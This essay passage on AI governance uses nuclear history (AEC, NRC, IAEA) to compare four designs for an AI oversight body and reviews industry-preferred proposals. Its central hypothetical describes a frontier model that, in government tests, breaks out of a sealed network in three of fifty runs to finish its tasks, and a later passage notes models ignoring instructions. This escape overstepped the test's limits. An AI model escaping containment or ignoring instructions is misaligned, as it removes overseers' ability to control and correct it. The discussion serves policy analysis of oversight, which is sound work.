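*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to suggest how governments should handle AI. Critics often reject such comparisons because the technologies are so different, but Hatz thinks they miss how researchers use the history. Researchers draw on it for a vocabulary to describe rivalry between powers, for warnings about policies that failed, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The AEC is most useful as a warning, which does not require the two technologies to be alike in every way.

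Most of these works concern weapons, international rivalry or treaties. A newer group covers domestic safety regulation, and several of its papers propose a single outside body, modeled on the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration, with a clear mandate to audit AI companies or respond to incidents. These proposals borrow arrangements that followed a reform, and may overlook why Congress needed to make it.

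Hatz also reports other researchers' basic objection that nuclear history happened only once and cannot be rerun with a different policy. Japan's nuclear regulator and the American offshore drilling agency broaden the evidence on combined duties somewhat, but both drew attention because of disasters. Fewer people investigate agencies that combined duties without a disaster, which is why Carrigan's statistics are valuable despite their faults.

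This research discusses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) much more than the AEC. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) supports a similar body for AI that would align national rules, share information and help poorer countries build expertise. It concedes that criminals could use AI from any ordinary office, whereas nobody can hide a power plant. Wasil's *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024) cautions that the model has limits. Hatz reports that critics mention the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, and the number of private companies involved. Many of the researchers she reviewed think governments should combine features of several institutions rather than copy one.

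The IAEA also has a dual mandate, to promote nuclear energy and to check for its diversion to weapons. Law and Ho (2023) consider this mandate as a possible guide for AI in *Can a dual mandate be a model*. Afina and Lewis reject the nuclear model for AI, but they judge the agency's inspections "extraordinarily successful" apart from its failure in Iraq in the late 1980s. If they are right, the agency has done both jobs for decades without the first ruining the second.

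The difference probably lies in how much judgment the work requires. IAEA inspectors mainly measure nuclear material and compare it with what a government has declared, so they have little room to change the answer even if they want to promote nuclear power. AEC officials had to decide how much safety was enough with no agreed way to measure it, so their hopes for the industry could influence the decision without anyone falsifying a result. Promotion also helps the IAEA's inspectors, because countries accept inspections partly in return for help with nuclear technology.

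AI safety is much closer to the AEC's situation. The policy plan *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that several federal agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities, and the safeguards each level requires. At present the leading developers set their own levels and safeguards. An agreed scale would limit the harm a combined mandate could do, since an official who wanted to release a dangerous model would first have to misclassify it. But people would still argue about where each category begins. Röhrlich observes that governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear activities, and that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay.

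### Four ways to organise the job

Congress could organise AI oversight in at least four ways. Each has a rough precedent in nuclear history and a rough counterpart among current proposals.

| Design | Nuclear precedent | Closest AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One agency with every function | The AEC before 1961 | A government-led AI project that judged its own models |
| One agency with internal separation | The AEC from 1961 to 1975 | The Frontier Act's under secretary in the Commerce Department |
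| One broad regulator with no promotional duty | The NRC | Sunstein's commission |
| Several regulators, one per hazard | The agencies that shared responsibility for uranium miners | The ATOMIC Act, which covers only nuclear-related risks |

A hypothetical case shows the differences. Suppose the US government has paid half the cost of a frontier model that a private company trained on a national laboratory's supercomputer, and the president has announced a release date. Five weeks before the release, government testers give the model routine maintenance jobs inside a sealed computer network. In three of fifty runs, it breaks out of the network to finish the job. Engineers think a repair will take three months, and a rival country plans to launch a comparable model in six weeks.

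With three failures in fifty runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent. Officials can therefore call the failures a fluke if they want the release, or alarming if they are cautious. More runs would narrow the range, but the company could still argue that the test network was unrealistic, as reactor experts said of the Idaho cooling tests.

**One agency with every function.** The head of this agency would learn of the result almost at once, because the testers and the people funding the model would work for him. Engineers could start on the repair the same day, which is an advantage. But he alone would decide whether to stop a release he had promised the president and whether to publish the result, and he could cite national security as a respectable reason not to publish. AEC officials faced easier versions of this choice with the 1965 accident study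 and the Idaho tests, and both times they tried to keep the news inside the government.

**One agency with internal separation.** The chief tester would learn of the result first and could object in writing. The agency's leaders would still decide, and they could ask him to keep the objection private, as the AEC's commissioners asked their reactor advisers to do in 1966. If a law let the tester publish his findings, the leaders could still overrule him but could not hide it. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could halt the work only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and three escapes from a test network might not qualify.

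**One broad regulator with no promotional duty.** This regulator would learn of the failure only if the law let it test the model itself or made the developer hand over the results. Its commissioners could stop the release without admitting that a project of their own had failed. Devanney would object that they had no reason to care about the rival's launch, and losing a technological lead could do serious harm. Sunstein's outline partly answers this by requiring the commission to weigh costs against benefits when it writes rules and, in certain cases, to consult officials such as the secretaries of defence and state, whose job would be to make the case for speed.

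The project's backers would have two ways around such a regulator. The president could dismiss its commissioners, or the government could declare the model a defence system outside the regulator's jurisdiction, much as weapons plants and the new test reactors have not needed NRC licences. An AI law would need a clause covering government-funded models, like the one in the 1974 Act for ERDA's demonstration reactors. A duty to publish every decision would make it harder to dismiss a commissioner quietly.

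**Several regulators, one per hazard.** The outcome would depend on how officials classified the failure. Breaking out of a network resembles a cyberattack, but nobody was misusing the model and it attacked no outside target. The cyber regulator could reasonably say the case belonged to someone else, as the AEC did with waste heat. If each regulator could veto a release, the project's backers would have to win all of them over. If the regulators had to act together, the release date might pass while they argued, as federal agencies argued for years over radon in uranium mines. This design would be best at making the failure public, because any regulator could publish it, as the Public Health Service did with the miners' deaths.

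The broad regulator does best in this case, provided the law covers government-backed models. It could stop the release on its own authority, and none of its members would have promised the president a date for it.

### Arrangements that industry prefers

AI companies and the administration have favoured other arrangements. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models, and Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the department lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The government could probably stop the hypothetical model in much the same way. But it would not have to explain its reasons, and the officials who could stop the release would belong to an administration that wanted the model released.

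According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October would require an independent evaluator to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then ask a federal court in Washington to halt the release. The danger would have to include a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. No other department could order a halt.

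A judge with no stake in the model would be better placed to decide than an AEC commissioner, but in the hypothetical case the judge could act only if the Commerce Department sued. The evaluator would also have to argue that three escapes from a test network meant a danger of that size. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the bill would make developers publish their test results, which might matter more than the court. The bill would also override some state laws.

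Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on something similar. The nuclear industry's own inspectors helped improve reactors after 1979, but they were backed by an independent regulator that could close a plant, and Hassabis's body would probably need similar backing.

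### Safeguards the nuclear record supports

Congress could add safeguards to any of the four designs, and some have much more support in nuclear history than others.

The nuclear record gives the strongest support to publishing results. Different officials withheld bad news about different hazards, from the 1965 accident study to the wells at Fernald, so the secrecy was not one person's mistake. Each time, the secrecy delayed outside scrutiny or damaged trust. Publication is harder with AI because the details of a test can teach an attacker how to misuse a model. A law could require the agency to publish its verdict at once but allow it to withhold the test method for a fixed period. Someone other than the head of the project should decide what to withhold.

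The case for giving regulators their own research money rests mainly on one episode that historians have documented thoroughly, Milton Shaw's cuts to reactor safety research. Money alone may not be enough, because the NRC still depended on ERDA's laboratories. An AI regulator could be in the same position if it had money for tests but had to ask the Department of Energy for computer time or developers for access to unreleased models.

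Insiders repeatedly noticed nuclear problems before the public did, including advisers on the Fermi reactor and scientists at Oak Ridge and in Idaho. This is good evidence that dissenting experts are worth hearing, but there is much less evidence that protecting them by law would have changed what the AEC decided. The reactor advisers already had a legal duty to publish their advice on each plant when they agreed in 1966 to hold back a general warning about all large reactors. An AI law should therefore cover warnings about whole types of model, and let individual committee members publish when the rest prefer to wait.

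The argument for having more than one oversight committee depends largely on a single comparison, between the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and successors such as Morris Udall's committee, which was more willing to question the NRC. But the Joint Committee's leaders had also attacked the AEC for leniency over the Fermi reactor. Another committee would not help much if all the committees wanted the same thing, as may happen. Congress, for example, pressed the offshore drilling agency for oil and revenue. Adding committees would take little effort, but the evidence that it helps is modest.

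The idea of giving each hazard equal standing has the weakest direct support. It rests mainly on one internal AEC study, which found that the regulators had neglected plutonium theft. The Senate committee proposed a separate bureau for plutonium security, but Congress never fully tried this, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

The precaution still makes sense for AI. The government's classified test of frontier models covers only cyberattacks, which officials can count more easily than they can measure a model's tendency to ignore its instructions. A broad AI regulator would need a senior official for loss of control, equal in rank to the one for cyberattacks and with a separate budget. Otherwise its staff would probably spend most of their time on the hazard they already knew how to test.
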